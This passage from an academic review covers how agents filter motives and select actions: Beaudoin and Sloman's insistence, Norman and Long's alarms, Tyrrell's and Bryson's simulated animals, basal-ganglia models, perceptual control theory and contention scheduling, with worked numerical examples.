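The illustrative rule treats importance as a number. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that this is often a mistake, for two reasons. First, facts can affect a decision without being turned into quantities. For example, a committee member may refuse to tolerate unjustified discrimination and oppose any proposal that involves it. Giving this norm an infinite weight adds nothing to the explanation. People also make decisions of the form "do this unless that happens", which contain a condition but no weight.

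Their second reason is that some concerns, such as a person's health and her friendships, are independent of one another. Suppose that a swim scores 6 for health and dinner with a friend scores 4 for friendship. It doesn't follow that she should swim, because there is no fixed rate for comparing health with friendship. Often the agent can have only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of goals have no ranking. Beaudoin and Sloman add that a common scale would make preferences transitive, so that anyone who ranked A above B and B above C would also rank A above C. They say that people's preferences are not transitive.

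The claim about transitivity is the weakest part of the argument. People might have a single scale and read it inaccurately, or have one that shifts from day to day, and either would produce the same inconsistencies. But the point about independent concerns doesn't rely on the transitivity claim.

An obvious reply is that the person has only one evening. If she goes swimming, then whatever settled the matter has in effect ranked the swim above the dinner, and any working selector implies some ranking of the options it selects among. This is correct, but a ranking is much less than a scale. Replacing the importances 9, 8 and 5 in the nursery with 3, 2 and 1 leaves the ranking unchanged, yet with a threshold of 1 the battery would then interrupt when two minutes remained instead of eight. The filter depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. Nor does a choice on one evening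 commit her to the same choice on the next. She might alternate, or swim only if she has had no exercise that week. (Whether an agent can rationally leave some options unranked is a separate, formal question.)

Beaudoin and Sloman's own nursemaids attach a numerical intensity to every signal. This is consistent with their argument, because insistence only determines whether a motive gets considered, and deliberation can then weigh the reasons in some other way. But an agent whose values have no common scale may still rely on one to decide which of those values it thinks about. A designer who sets the injured baby's insistence at 0.5 has already judged how injuries compare with ditches, and if the threshold is 1, the nursemaid will never get to reconsider that judgement.

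### Filtering by alarms

Norman and Long, in *Alarms*, describe a filter that they implemented for an agent running a simulated warehouse. Each goal has an alarm, whose intensity changes over time. In the simplest case, the intensity is zero until the earliest time at which it would make sense to act. It then rises in a straight line and reaches its maximum at the latest time at which the agent could start and still meet the deadline. The maximum reflects the goal's importance. Between those two times, the intensity is

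*i*(*t*) = *i*<sub>max</sub> · (*t* − *t*<sub>earliest</sub>) / (*t*<sub>latest</sub> − *t*<sub>earliest</sub>)

In Norman's later simulation, the agent had a goal of recharging itself between 1 p.m. and 3 p.m., with a maximum intensity of 10. Recharging takes half an hour, so the latest starting time was 2:30. At 2 p.m., sixty of the ninety minutes before that time had passed, so the intensity was 10 × 60 / 90 = 6.67. This was above the threshold of 5.5, so the agent considered recharging. Unlike the nursery rule, the formula allows for the time the task will take and prevents a trivial goal from exceeding its own low maximum, however close its deadline.

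An unexpected opportunity or danger raises an alarm's intensity, and time already committed to other tasks makes the alarm go off earlier. If the agent considers a goal and postpones it, the intensity drops and then builds up again, so the same goal doesn't interrupt continually.

The threshold is the same for all alarms and rises as the agent gets busier. Norman controls it much as a thermostat controls temperature. The threshold rises when alarms go off too often for the agent's workload and falls when they go off too rarely. Suppose a tenth of the agent's 20 alarms exceed the threshold at any time, so two goals come up for consideration in each cycle. With 40 alarms, four would come up at the same threshold, so the threshold would rise until only about a twentieth of the alarms exceeded it.

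Without a limit, this control could shut out an emergency while the agent is busy with something trivial. Norman and Long give the example of Dudley, a hungry hero, and Nell, who is tied to a railway track. The threshold should be high enough during the rescue that hunger doesn't interrupt Dudley, but low enough during lunch that Nell's danger does. Norman caps the threshold at a weighted average of the importances of the actions in the agent's current plan, so eating, which is not very important, cannot raise it far.

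The ceiling makes the argument about scales harder to dismiss. Norman concedes that goals may be only partially ordered by importance, but he expects this to affect only the implementation of his design. However, an agent cannot average the importance of goals it can only partly rank, so without a common scale Norman would need another way to keep the threshold down.

In a short test, Norman and Long tracked two of an agent's goals, serving a customer and restocking the warehouse. The customer arrived early, at time 20, which pushed the alarm for that goal over the threshold. The agent began preparing the order, and the threshold rose. The restocking alarm peaked at about time 35 but did not cross the threshold. The agent finished with the customer at time 38, the threshold fell, and at time 50 the agent turned to restocking.

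Norman's later simulation covers 24 hours and begins at 6 a.m. with 29 goals, one of which the agent is already pursuing. With the threshold at 5, seven alarms went off immediately, and the agent took up four of those goals and postponed the other three. The alarm for tidying one of the rooms reached its maximum of 5 at 2 p.m., but the threshold was higher than that until 8 p.m., so the agent didn't consider tidying the room until then. The alarm for saving the stock from a faulty freezer had a maximum of 12. It had risen to 6 by 2:05 p.m., when the threshold was 5.5, and the agent had saved the stock by 3 p.m. During the night, the threshold fell as low as 2.5, and the agent took up minor goals well before they were due.

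The results are sensible, but Norman simulated sensing, planning and the consideration of goals by hand, and gave the program a threshold at each step. The simulation therefore shows that alarms produce a reasonable schedule when someone chooses suitable thresholds. It can't show that the filter prevents overload, because it had no working planner to overload and no unfiltered agent to compare with the single filtered one.

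Norman also points out a drawback of hiding goals from the planner. An agent may set off on one errand and then have to turn back for another, when it could have combined the two if it had considered both at the start. People seem to avoid some of this by thinking about later tasks in quiet moments. Norman's agent cannot, because a goal's alarm stays at zero until it makes sense to act on the goal.

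### Removing features from GRUE

Gordon's GRUE (Goal and Resource Using Entity) generates goals in response to its situation and gives each one a priority, which can change as the situation does. Each goal has a ready-made plan that specifies the resources it needs by their properties, such as an object of a certain kind or an amount of health. The goal with the highest priority gets first choice of resources, and actions for other goals can run in the same cycle if they do not conflict with it.

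Gordon tested nine features of the design by comparing the complete agent with versions that lacked one or more of them. Three features concern which goals compete and how strongly. GRUE generates goals only in appropriate situations, sets their priorities to suit the situation, and keeps updating those priorities. One altered version generated every goal in every situation, another never updated its priorities, and a third gave each goal a constant priority. A fourth generated every goal and kept their priorities constant.

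The agents ran in two environments. Tileworld is a simple test world where the agent collects tiles, uses them to fill holes and avoids obstacles. Gordon varied how many objects it contained and how fast it changed. Unreal Tournament is a commercial combat game, which allowed a wider range of goals. Gordon ran some versions there alone and others against an opponent.

The three goal features improved performance under all the conditions Gordon used. The other six had mixed results. Features that let the agent prefer some resources to others, or request an amount within a range, helped when there was an opportunity to use them. Reserving a resource for one plan, keeping the same resource from one cycle to the next, and carrying out several actions at once were less useful. In one Tileworld case, the agent did better without reserved resources.

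The version that generated every goal is the most relevant to attention. It performed worse, which suggests that letting irrelevant goals compete does harm. However, GRUE excludes these goals by not generating them, which happens before a filter would act. Gordon lists a self-adjusting filter as a possible extension, so the experiments did not test a moving threshold like Norman's. The Tileworld agent also had plans for only three kinds of task, far too few to be likely to overload it. Finally, Gordon removed each feature from an agent designed to have it, and an agent designed from the start to keep every goal under consideration might have coped better.

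## Choosing which motive controls action

Gordon's agents could act on several goals at once as long as the actions did not conflict, but actions often conflict. If the ditch and the battery both get past the nursemaid's filter and only one nanny is free, that nanny can drive towards the first baby or the second but not both. Action selection is the process that settles which competing motive controls behaviour now.

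Most research on this problem has concerned animals. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) describes a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. It could graze, head for the water hole or stand still to avoid detection, but its muscles can do only one of these at a time. The selection mechanisms Tyrrell studied pick an action based on the current state of the body and the surroundings, then pick again a moment later, without planning ahead.

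### What a good selector does

Tyrrell lists fourteen requirements for a selector, several of which concern when to switch. An animal that has walked a long way to a pool should drink more than one mouthful, even if hunger has meanwhile become slightly stronger than thirst. It should also tend to finish a sequence it has begun, such as approaching a mate, courting and mating. But it must break off at once if a predator appears, and it should take a rare opportunity when one comes up, so a selector that persists too strongly will handle these interruptions badly.

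An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty should eat food that is already here rather than set off towards distant water, because something may interrupt the journey. It should also be able to choose an action that is second-best for each of two needs when that action is the best for both together.

The needs also differ in kind. Hunger builds up slowly and returns after every meal. The need to escape depends entirely on whether a predator is nearby. A cliff rules out some actions without requiring any particular one. Tyrrell warns that a selector designed for hunger may handle cliffs badly.

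### Letting the strongest motive win

The simplest selector, called winner-take-all, calculates a strength for each drive and takes whatever action is best for the strongest one alone. It responds quickly to danger if the designer gives escape a high enough strength, but it can waste a lot of time when two drives are nearly equal.

Suppose an animal's hunger is 50 and its thirst is 49. Food and water are four minutes' walk apart, and each minute of eating or drinking lowers the relevant drive by 5. The animal eats for a minute, which lowers its hunger to 45. Thirst is now stronger, so the animal walks to the water, drinks for a minute, which lowers its thirst to 44, and walks back to the food. In the first half-hour, it spends six minutes eating or drinking and 24 minutes walking. Researchers call this dithering. If both drives also grew by more than half a point a minute, the animal would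 get steadily hungrier and thirstier even with plenty of food and water in reach.

Adding a small bonus to the drive for the current activity fixes this. With a bonus of 10, the animal eats for three minutes, drinks for five, eats for five more and drinks for five more. It makes three journeys instead of six and spends 18 minutes of the same half-hour eating or drinking. A predator that produces a drive of 95 still interrupts the first meal immediately, because hunger plus the bonus is only 60. With a bonus of 50, the total would be 100 and the animal would keep eating.

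The bonus can be implicit. Tyrrell describes a model by Ludlow in which the active drive suppresses its rivals. If it suppresses them by 1.2 times its own strength, an animal eating with a hunger of 50 will not switch to drinking until its thirst exceeds 60.

Tyrrell's own remedy was to make each drive depend on what the animal can perceive or remember, as well as on what it lacks. The strength of the drive for water was

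0.95 · (*d* + *d* · *s*)

where *d* is the water deficit and *s* is how strongly the animal perceives or remembers a source of water. (He added a little when the animal's health was low, and capped the total at 0.95.) With a deficit of 0.5, the strength is 0.475 when there is no water in sight or memory, and 0.855 when *s* is 0.8. An animal that has reached the pool therefore tends to stay there, and one that comes across a pool on its way elsewhere may stop to drink. Simpler formulas don't work. If the strength were *d* + *s*, an animal that had drunk its fill would still be drawn to every pool it passed. If it were *d* · *s*, an animal dying of thirst would not look for water unless it already knew where some was.

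### Tinbergen's hierarchy

A fish driven to reproduce may fight, court or build a nest, and the drive alone does not determine which. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, proposed that instincts form a hierarchy, with general instincts such as reproduction at the top, more specific activities such as fighting below them, and particular actions at the bottom.

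Activation enters at the top, mostly from internal causes such as hormones, and flows downwards, but each lower centre stays blocked until the right stimulus appears. When a male stickleback is ready to breed, for example, the sight of another male in his territory unblocks fighting. Centres on the same level also suppress one another, so usually only one stays active. The result is a series of winner-take-all contests, each among a few options.

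This saves the animal from comparing everything it could do, but it makes the first contest very important. If the fish wrongly settles on feeding, no stimulus for fighting, however strong, can make it fight. Tyrrell also points out that the top level needs a good deal of information about the lower ones. Feeding is a better choice when food is nearby, so the centre for feeding has to receive the same information about food as the centre for eating it.

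### Maes's spreading activation

In *How to Do the Right Thing* (1989), Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed a network in which no part of the agent has the job of choosing what to do. Each possible behaviour is a node with three lists: the conditions it requires, the conditions it is likely to make true, and the conditions it is likely to make false.

In the network, the agent's goals add energy to the behaviours that would achieve them, and its surroundings add energy to those whose conditions are already true. A behaviour that cannot run yet then passes energy back to those that could supply its missing conditions, while one that can run passes energy forward to those it would make possible. Behaviours also drain energy from others that would undo their conditions. If any behaviour that can run has more energy than a threshold, the agent carries out the one with the most.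 Otherwise, the threshold falls by a tenth and the energy spreads again.

Suppose a thirsty animal sees a pool some way off. Thirst gives energy to "drink", but "drink" requires water within reach, so it passes energy to "approach water". The sight of the pool also gives energy to "approach water". The animal walks to the pool, where "drink" can run, and so completes both steps in order without having stored a plan.

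The network also has trouble balancing persistence and flexibility. Rhodes (1995), in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, extended it to tasks with longer sequences of actions, such as finding a hammer and pounding a nail. When an action failed, the agent often repeated it indefinitely. When Rhodes changed the settings to make the agent less persistent, it often kept switching between two ways of reaching the goal. He thought this happened because the network had no memory of which behaviours had already run and whether they had worked.

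### Adding up preferences

A selector that lets only the strongest motive choose can never take a good compromise. Suppose an animal has to choose between three paths, which score as follows for food and water:

| Path | Food | Water | Sum | Greatest loss to either need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 | 3 |

If hunger is stronger, the animal takes path A, and if thirst is stronger, it takes path B. It never takes path C, although C would provide most of the food and water it needs. A selector that adds the scores takes C when the two needs are equal. If it first multiplies each score by the strength of the need, it still takes C as long as the weaker need is more than three-sevenths as strong as the stronger one. Adding favours a compromise only when its total is the highest, so the animal would never take C if C scored only 4 for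 each need.

Another rule, which also selects C, is to choose the path on which the worse-off need loses least. Bryson reports in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that Mark Humphrys favoured a rule of this kind after comparing several. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) describes a mind as a set of selfish behaviours that compete for control and adapt using an algorithm he calls W-learning.

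In 1989, the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton built a hierarchy that adds preferences together. As in Tinbergen's scheme, activation flows from general needs down to particular actions, but no centre shuts down its rivals. Every need passes down its preferences as positive or negative numbers, and only the final actions compete. Tyrrell calls this a free-flow hierarchy. He compares it to a prime minister who hears every department's view of every policy before deciding, instead of doing whatever best suits the department with the most urgent problem.

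The difference is clearest with hazards. An animal might have a cliff to the north and food to the west. If the motive to avoid the cliff alone controls its action, the animal goes south, directly away from the cliff. In a free-flow hierarchy, the cliff counts heavily against going north but hardly at all against going west, so the animal goes west toward the food.

Simply adding up the preferences worked poorly, however. In Tyrrell's first version, the animal was always on the move and hardly ever ate, drank or mated. Many needs give an animal some reason to move, while only hunger gives it a reason to eat, so movements got the highest totals. Some of the reasons for moving were also counted more than once. An animal might go west because it can see food there, because it remembers food there, and because it might find food by exploring there, but a single meal would satisfy the hunger behind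 all three. Even when the reasons come from different needs, the animal will probably be interrupted before it satisfies them all.

Tyrrell therefore penalised actions whose benefits were delayed or uncertain, and he replaced the sum of preferences with a compromise between that sum and the largest single preference.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Tyrrell compared the mechanisms in a simulated world where a small animal had to find food and water, keep itself clean and at the right temperature, avoid hazards and two kinds of predator, return to its den at night, and mate. Its senses were unreliable and it could get lost. He scored each animal by how many times it mated before it died. He ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four versions of the world, the standard one and three with altered perception, navigation or movement.

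| Mechanism | Average score | Range across the four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy, with Tyrrell's changes | 8.31 | 3.61 to 13.38 |
| Strongest drive wins | 6.23 | 3.29 to 8.78 |
| Hierarchy with a contest at every level | 6.11 | 3.48 to 7.79 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.71 | 1.40 to 4.58 |
| Maes's network | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

The hierarchy with a contest at every level was a general version of Tinbergen's idea, because his account was too vague to program. It did no better than a plain competition between drives, so hierarchy on its own seems to have contributed little. Below the top level, it had the same nodes, connections and weights as the free-flow hierarchy, but it discarded the losing preferences at each stage. Tyrrell attributes most of the difference in their performance to this loss of information, which prevented the animal from finding compromises. The comparison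 is good evidence for that explanation, although the two designs also calculated the strengths of their top-level needs differently.

In the model of Konrad Lorenz, another founder of the field, motivation accumulates like water in a tank until the animal performs the right action. Tyrrell found that the tank levels did not match the animal's needs, so it might be very thirsty when the tank for drinking was nearly empty. Maes's network did badly because it often selected approaching something over consuming what was already there. Goals fed energy to "drink" directly but to "approach water" only through "drink", and Tyrrell could not find a way to divide the energy fairly among all the behaviours.

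These scores depend partly on how much freedom each proposal gave Tyrrell. Rosenblatt and Payton had not specified how to combine preferences, so he could try several rules until one worked. With plain addition and no penalties, their design scored zero, which would have put it last. Maes had specified almost everything, and Tyrrell acknowledges that this left less room for a favourable interpretation. He spent about the same time tuning each mechanism, but he did so by hand, and he regards small differences between the scores as weak evidence. (He left out Rodney Brooks's layered robots, on the grounds that their design was a way of building selectors and did not say how to select.)

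### Bryson's simpler animal

Tyrrell thought a selector should keep all its information until the last moment. Bryson tested the opposite view in the same world, using an architecture called Edmund that ignores most of its motives most of the time. Edmund has a short list of drives in order of priority, each with a condition that triggers it. In every cycle, it finds the highest drive whose condition holds, takes one step of that drive's plan, and then returns to the top of the list. An animal pursuing a mate ignores food, but it flees if it notices a predator, because fleeing is higher on the list. Some drives, such as looking around for predators, become inactive for at least five cycles after each turn, which lets the drives below them act.

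Bryson ran Edmund against Tyrrell's free-flow hierarchy in his four worlds, and then again with much less food.

| World | Edmund | Free-flow | Edmund, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Altered navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

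Edmund won in three of the four worlds, but its overall lead with normal food was not statistically significant. With scarce food, its overall lead was significant, though it still lost in the world with altered movement. Bryson observes that the free-flow hierarchy seemed particularly well adapted to that world, where running and mating used much less energy.

Bryson's explanation is that ignoring information makes an agent easier to design. The Edmund animal had 26 thresholds to set, most of them at one of four standard values, while the free-flow animal had 264 weights and 339 nodes. Programming the Edmund animal took about six days, and when it did something foolish, Bryson could usually see why. For example, it kept dying because it froze when it saw cat-like predators, so Bryson removed that response.

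The scores may overstate Edmund's advantage, because the two designs were tuned differently. Bryson tried 4,400 random combinations of six of Edmund's thresholds and kept the best, which raised the average score by a quarter. Tyrrell had tuned the weights of his free-flow hierarchy by hand, and a similar search might have improved them too. A defender of Edmund could reply that this is Bryson's point, since six thresholds are far easier to search than 264 weights. That would show that Edmund is easier to get right, but not that a well-tuned free-flow hierarchy would lose to it.

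Edmund still used some compromise. Bryson's animal had accidents at cliffs while chasing mates, so Bryson made it take cliffs into account when choosing a direction. It also combined several perceptions when choosing where to run from a predator. A single drive had control, but other concerns still affected the animal's direction. This suggests that one motive can control action while others rule out particular ways of satisfying it.

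### A selector in the brain

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) propose in *The basal ganglia* that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved as a specialised central device for resolving conflicts between systems that need the same limited resource. That resource may be the muscles or the capacity for thought.

A central selector needs far fewer connections than direct competition between systems. If 20 systems suppress one another directly, each needs a connection to each of the other 19, or 380 in all. With a central selector, each system needs one connection to the selector and one back, or 40 in all. Adding another system then takes two more connections instead of 40.

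The basal ganglia work mainly by removing inhibition. Their output cells are active most of the time and inhibit the areas that produce movement. Requests for action arrive at the striatum, the main input structure. When striatal cells for one action become active, they inhibit the output cells that were holding that action back, and the action can go ahead. Meanwhile, the subthalamic nucleus excites the output cells more generally, which keeps the other actions inhibited. *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 1998) drew attention to the rich connections within these structures.

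A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this produces a choice. In this example, the brake on each action is 0.4, plus half the sum of all the requests, minus 1.25 times the request for that action. If the requests for eating and drinking are 0.8 and 0.4, the brake on eating is 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0, so the animal eats. The brake on drinking is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 it would be with no requests at all. If drinking had been the only request, its brake would have fallen to 0.1, so a request that would almost succeed alone can fail against a stronger one.

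A selector like this takes one option and suppresses the rest, much like the winner-take-all designs that Tyrrell found inadequate. This need not be a weakness if other parts of the brain have already combined the animal's concerns, as Edmund did when it picked a direction. The basal ganglia might then choose between "approach the food by the safe route" and "drink" without having to work out the safe route.

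To test whether the circuit could select actions outside a purely abstract model, Prescott, Gurney and colleagues (2002), in *The Robot Basal Ganglia*, used a computer model of it to control a robot. Later, Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, varied the simulated level of dopamine, a chemical that the real circuit needs in the right amount. Some of the resulting changes in the robot's behaviour were comparable to the effects of human disorders that involve dopamine. These robots are evidence that a circuit of this kind can select actions, but they can't show that the brain uses it to do so, because their designers gave them no other way to choose.

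Medical evidence is mixed on whether the basal ganglia act as a central selector of actions. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus can make a person's limbs fling about uncontrollably, as one would expect if it helps to hold back unwanted movements. But surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease by destroying part of the basal ganglia's output structure. If that structure restrained every action, one might expect the patients to start doing many things at once, and they generally do not. Newborn animals also act before the outputs of their basal ganglia are fully connected, which is hard to reconcile with a single central selector. The reticular formation, an older network in the brainstem, may do some of the selecting.

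Some neuroscientists hold that the basal ganglia set the vigour of an action, meaning its speed and force, more than they choose which action to take. Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, fits this view fairly well. Patients' movements become slow and small, but a patient who reaches for a cup is usually reaching for what he wanted. But patients also have trouble starting movements, which could be a failure of either selection or vigour. The same circuit might well do both, if it selects an action by reducing the inhibition on it and sets the speed by how much it reduces that inhibition. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter could disturb the output of the basal ganglia while an animal chose between a large reward and a small one. The animal should take the small reward more often if the basal ganglia select actions, and go to the large one more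 slowly if they only set vigour.

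## Carrying out a choice through levels of control

A selector may choose "move the baby away from the ditch", but the robot nanny's motors can't carry out that instruction directly. The robot has to turn it into a route, then into speeds and turns, and then into currents for the wheel motors, and correct each of these when the floor is slippery or the baby crawls off. Most designs do this with levels of control, in which slower, more general processes direct faster, more specific ones. The designs differ mainly in what the upper levels send to the lower ones.

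### Feedback loops and how they stack

The simplest component is a negative feedback loop. It compares a quantity the agent perceives with a reference value, which specifies what that quantity should be. The difference, called the error, drives an action that changes the surroundings to reduce it. Someone who wants a bath at 38 degrees and feels that it is 34 turns up the hot tap and keeps adjusting it until the water feels right, without needing to know how hot the water in the pipe is.

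William Powers, who had trained in physics and engineering, began using such loops in the 1950s to build a general account of behaviour, which he called perceptual control theory. Its main claim is that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps changing how they move the steering wheel, but the car's position in the lane hardly changes. The driver is controlling that position and makes whatever movements keep it steady. *Beyond reward prediction errors* adds that the user of a machine such as a thermostat sets its reference value, whereas an organism's reference values come from within.

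In Powers's theory, most reference values come from other loops. A higher loop sets the reference value of a loop below it instead of moving muscles, and that loop may in turn set the reference value of a still lower one. *The Take Control Course* gives the example of a person whose goal of being successful sets a goal of meeting deadlines, which sets a goal of staying late to finish a project.

Two loops are enough to keep a car at a safe distance. Suppose a driver wants a gap of 40 metres behind a lorry that is travelling at 25 metres per second. The upper loop perceives the gap and sets a target speed:

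target speed = 25 + 0.25 × (gap − 40)

The lower loop perceives the car's speed and sets its acceleration:

acceleration = 0.5 × (target speed − speed)

The loops' gains, 0.25 and 0.5, set how strongly each responds to a given error. If the gap shrinks to 32 metres while the car is doing 25 metres per second, the upper loop lowers the target speed to 23, and the lower loop slows the car by 1 metre per second each second. About four seconds later, the gap has grown to 36 metres and the target speed has risen to 24. The car is now doing 23.8, so the driver is already accelerating gently, and the gap settles at 40. The upper loop only sets the target speed, while the lower loop works the pedals and, if a gust slows the car, starts to correct the speed before the gap has noticeably changed.

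The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had already proposed a similar unit in 1960, which they called test-operate-test-exit. In their example, a carpenter hammering a nail tests whether it sticks up, strikes it if it does, tests again, and exits when the nail is flush with the wood. These units also form a hierarchy, since striking consists of smaller units for lifting the hammer and bringing it down. However, a test-operate-test-exit unit passes control to whatever comes next once its test succeeds, while a loop in Powers's theory keeps running. The first arrangement suits tasks that end, such as hammering nails. The second suits tasks such as keeping a 40-metre gap while driving, because the gap can change again after the driver reaches it.

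### Conflict between loops

Stacked loops work smoothly as long as each lower loop gets a single reference value. Suppose the driver is late for an appointment, so one higher loop demands a speed of 30 metres per second, but a passenger feels sick, so another demands 20. If both loops have the same gain, *k*, the speed *x* stops changing when the two pushes cancel out:

*k*(30 − *x*) = *k*(*x* − 20)

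The solution is *x* = 25, so each loop has an error of 5 that it cannot remove. Raising both gains from 1 to 10 increases the strength of each loop's push from 5 to 50, but the speed stays at 25. Tripling only the first loop's gain moves the speed to 27.5, which is closer to that loop's target but still matches neither target.

A compromise of this kind is tolerable for speed, but at a fork in the road, steering halfway between left and right leads into the barrier. Loops therefore still need a selector when the options exclude one another.

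In Powers's theory, a still higher loop can resolve a conflict by changing one of the two reference values. The driver might decide that being a considerate friend matters more than being punctual, and stop aiming for 30. If no existing loop can do this, a process he called reorganisation makes trial-and-error changes to the control system itself until the errors fall. Therapists who use the theory encourage clients to talk about both sides of a conflict, hoping the clients will notice the higher goals behind it.

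The evidence for the lower levels of this hierarchy is much stronger than for the upper ones. Negative feedback in reflexes and bodily regulation is well established. The upper levels are supposed to control quantities such as honesty and self-worth, and according to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, Powers arrived at his eventual eleven levels through detailed introspection.

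### What else an upper level can send

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a different arrangement, called subsumption, for layered robots that Tyrrell left out of his comparison. Each layer connects sensors to motors and can run the robot by itself. In an early version, the bottom layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. An upper layer takes control by suppressing a signal inside a lower one and substituting its own. For example, the layer that heads for distant places replaces the random headings of the wandering layer.

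An upper loop in Powers's theory sets the lower loop's goal, but an upper layer in a subsumption robot only overwrites a signal, and the lower layer keeps running unchanged. This makes the robot hard to disable. If the top layer of a robot nanny built this way broke down, the nanny would stop fetching babies but would still keep out of the ditch. However, the designer has to decide in advance which signals each layer may replace, and this gets harder with every added layer.

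In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed that the upper level of human control influences a competition between schemas, which are stored routines for familiar actions such as making tea. It does not set targets or replace signals. A schema gains activation mainly from a larger routine that it belongs to, from objects and events that match its trigger conditions, and from the person's motives. Schemas that need the same hand or mental process inhibit one another, and a schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice call this process contention scheduling, and it does much the same job that Redgrave and his colleagues assign to the basal ganglia.

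Contention scheduling can run familiar activities without deliberate attention. Norman and Shallice add a supervisory attentional system for planning and for actions that are new, poorly learned, dangerous or critical. This system can also prevent a habitual action. It always works by adding activation to some schemas or taking it away from others.

Suppose a man driving home means to stop at a shop. As he reaches the turning, the routine for going home has an activation of 0.7 and the one for going to the shop has 0.5. If the supervisor adds 0.3 to the second, its activation of 0.8 exceeds 0.7 and he turns towards the shop. If he is thinking about an argument at work, the supervisor doesn't add the 0.3 and he drives home without stopping.

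In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) also have higher levels set the preferred outcomes of lower ones, although *The Take Control Course* claims that only perceptual control theory makes each level's output the reference value for the level below. Pezzulo and his co-authors trace their idea, which is close to Powers's, to early control theory. Their version belongs to active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. An agent represents a preferred outcome as one it expects. The upper level's "I'm dining in a restaurant" becomes a series of expected events for the level below, such as reading the menu, calling the waiter and ordering. Messages going up indicate how well events match these expectations.

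A second hierarchy, for motivation, sets the precision of each preference, which is the agent's confidence in that preference and determines how much weight it gets. Pezzulo and colleagues use the example of a diner who is tempted by cake but is on a diet. In a simplified calculation with invented numbers, hunger favours cake by 2 points and the diet favours fruit by 1. If the motivational hierarchy sets the precision of hunger at 0.5 and that of the diet at 1.5, the diner chooses fruit by 1.5 to 1. On the diner's birthday, the preferences might stay the same while the precision of the diet falls to 0.5, and cake would win by 1 to 0.5.

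Pezzulo and colleagues also suggest that habits can escape control when overtraining gives a low-level routine so much precision that messages from higher levels no longer affect it. The person then keeps doing something whose result they have stopped wanting. The theory is flexible enough to redescribe many findings this way, which makes it hard to test. Pezzulo and colleagues simulate a game in which a player must turn down a poor offer in the hope of a better one, and they acknowledge that the simulation is not explicitly hierarchical. It shows that active inference can hold back an impulsive action, but it does not test the two interacting hierarchies.

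### Slips and brain damage

People's mistakes are some of the best evidence about how they control routine actions. The psychologist James Reason asked volunteers to keep diaries of actions that did not go as planned. *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) describes one such study, in which 35 people averaged just under one slip a day. One person went to get his car, passed his gardening clothes on the way, and put on his boots and jacket as if to work in the garden. Others put shaving cream on a toothbrush or poured water into a teapot with no tea in it.

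These slips tend to happen when people are distracted and at points where one familiar routine could lead to several others. The wrong action is usually a well-formed piece of another routine, often one the person performs more frequently. One would expect this pattern if habits and nearby objects compete for control and a distracted supervisor fails to intervene. The diaries leave out slips that people didn't notice, so they are a better guide to the kinds of slip people make than to how many they make.

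Brain damage can produce more extreme errors. Some patients with utilisation behaviour pick up and use whatever objects are in front of them, even when this has nothing to do with the task. This fits the loss of a supervisor that normally suppresses such responses. Other patients can no longer keep the routine itself organised. Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues filmed 28 breakfasts with HH, a patient who had damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes. While making coffee, he put oatmeal in the mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each, although he had no difficulty recognising objects. Cooper and Shallice report that 80 per cent of his actions at first contributed to no part of the task, falling to 20 per cent as he recovered, but two of their critics later put the initial figure at about half.

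HH's case is a problem for the simplest version of Norman and Shallice's theory. If contention scheduling can run familiar routines unaided, losing the supervisor should not stop someone from making coffee. To explain HH, the theory needs the further assumption that the damage also affected contention scheduling. For almost twenty years the theory existed only in words, so nobody could check whether such damage would produce the observed errors.

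Cooper and Shallice therefore wrote a program that makes instant coffee. It has a node for each schema, arranged in a hierarchy with "make coffee" at the top, subtasks such as adding sugar below it, and simple actions such as picking up a spoon at the bottom. An active node passes activation to its components, subject to conditions that keep the steps in order, and rival nodes inhibit one another. The undamaged program produced organised sequences of actions. It left out steps when Cooper and Shallice weakened the influence of higher nodes on lower ones, and repeated steps when they weakened the inhibition between rivals. They judged the damaged program's behaviour to be qualitatively equivalent to that of Schwartz's patients.

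### Whether the hierarchy has to be built in

Cooper and Shallice built the hierarchy into their program. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) objected that this leaves out how people acquire one. They also argued that fixed nodes work badly for variations on a routine. For example, a waiter might have three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single schema for adding sugar could not vary with the customer, and separate schemas would not reflect how much the versions have in common.

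Botvinick and Plaut instead built a neural network with no schemas. Its inputs described the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and its outputs were actions such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". It had 50 internal units between the inputs and outputs. Their activity at each step also depended on their activity at the previous step, which gave the network a kind of memory. Botvinick and Plaut trained the network to predict the next action in correct sequences for making coffee and tea, each 20 to 37 steps long, and in single-step examples of what one can do with the objects.

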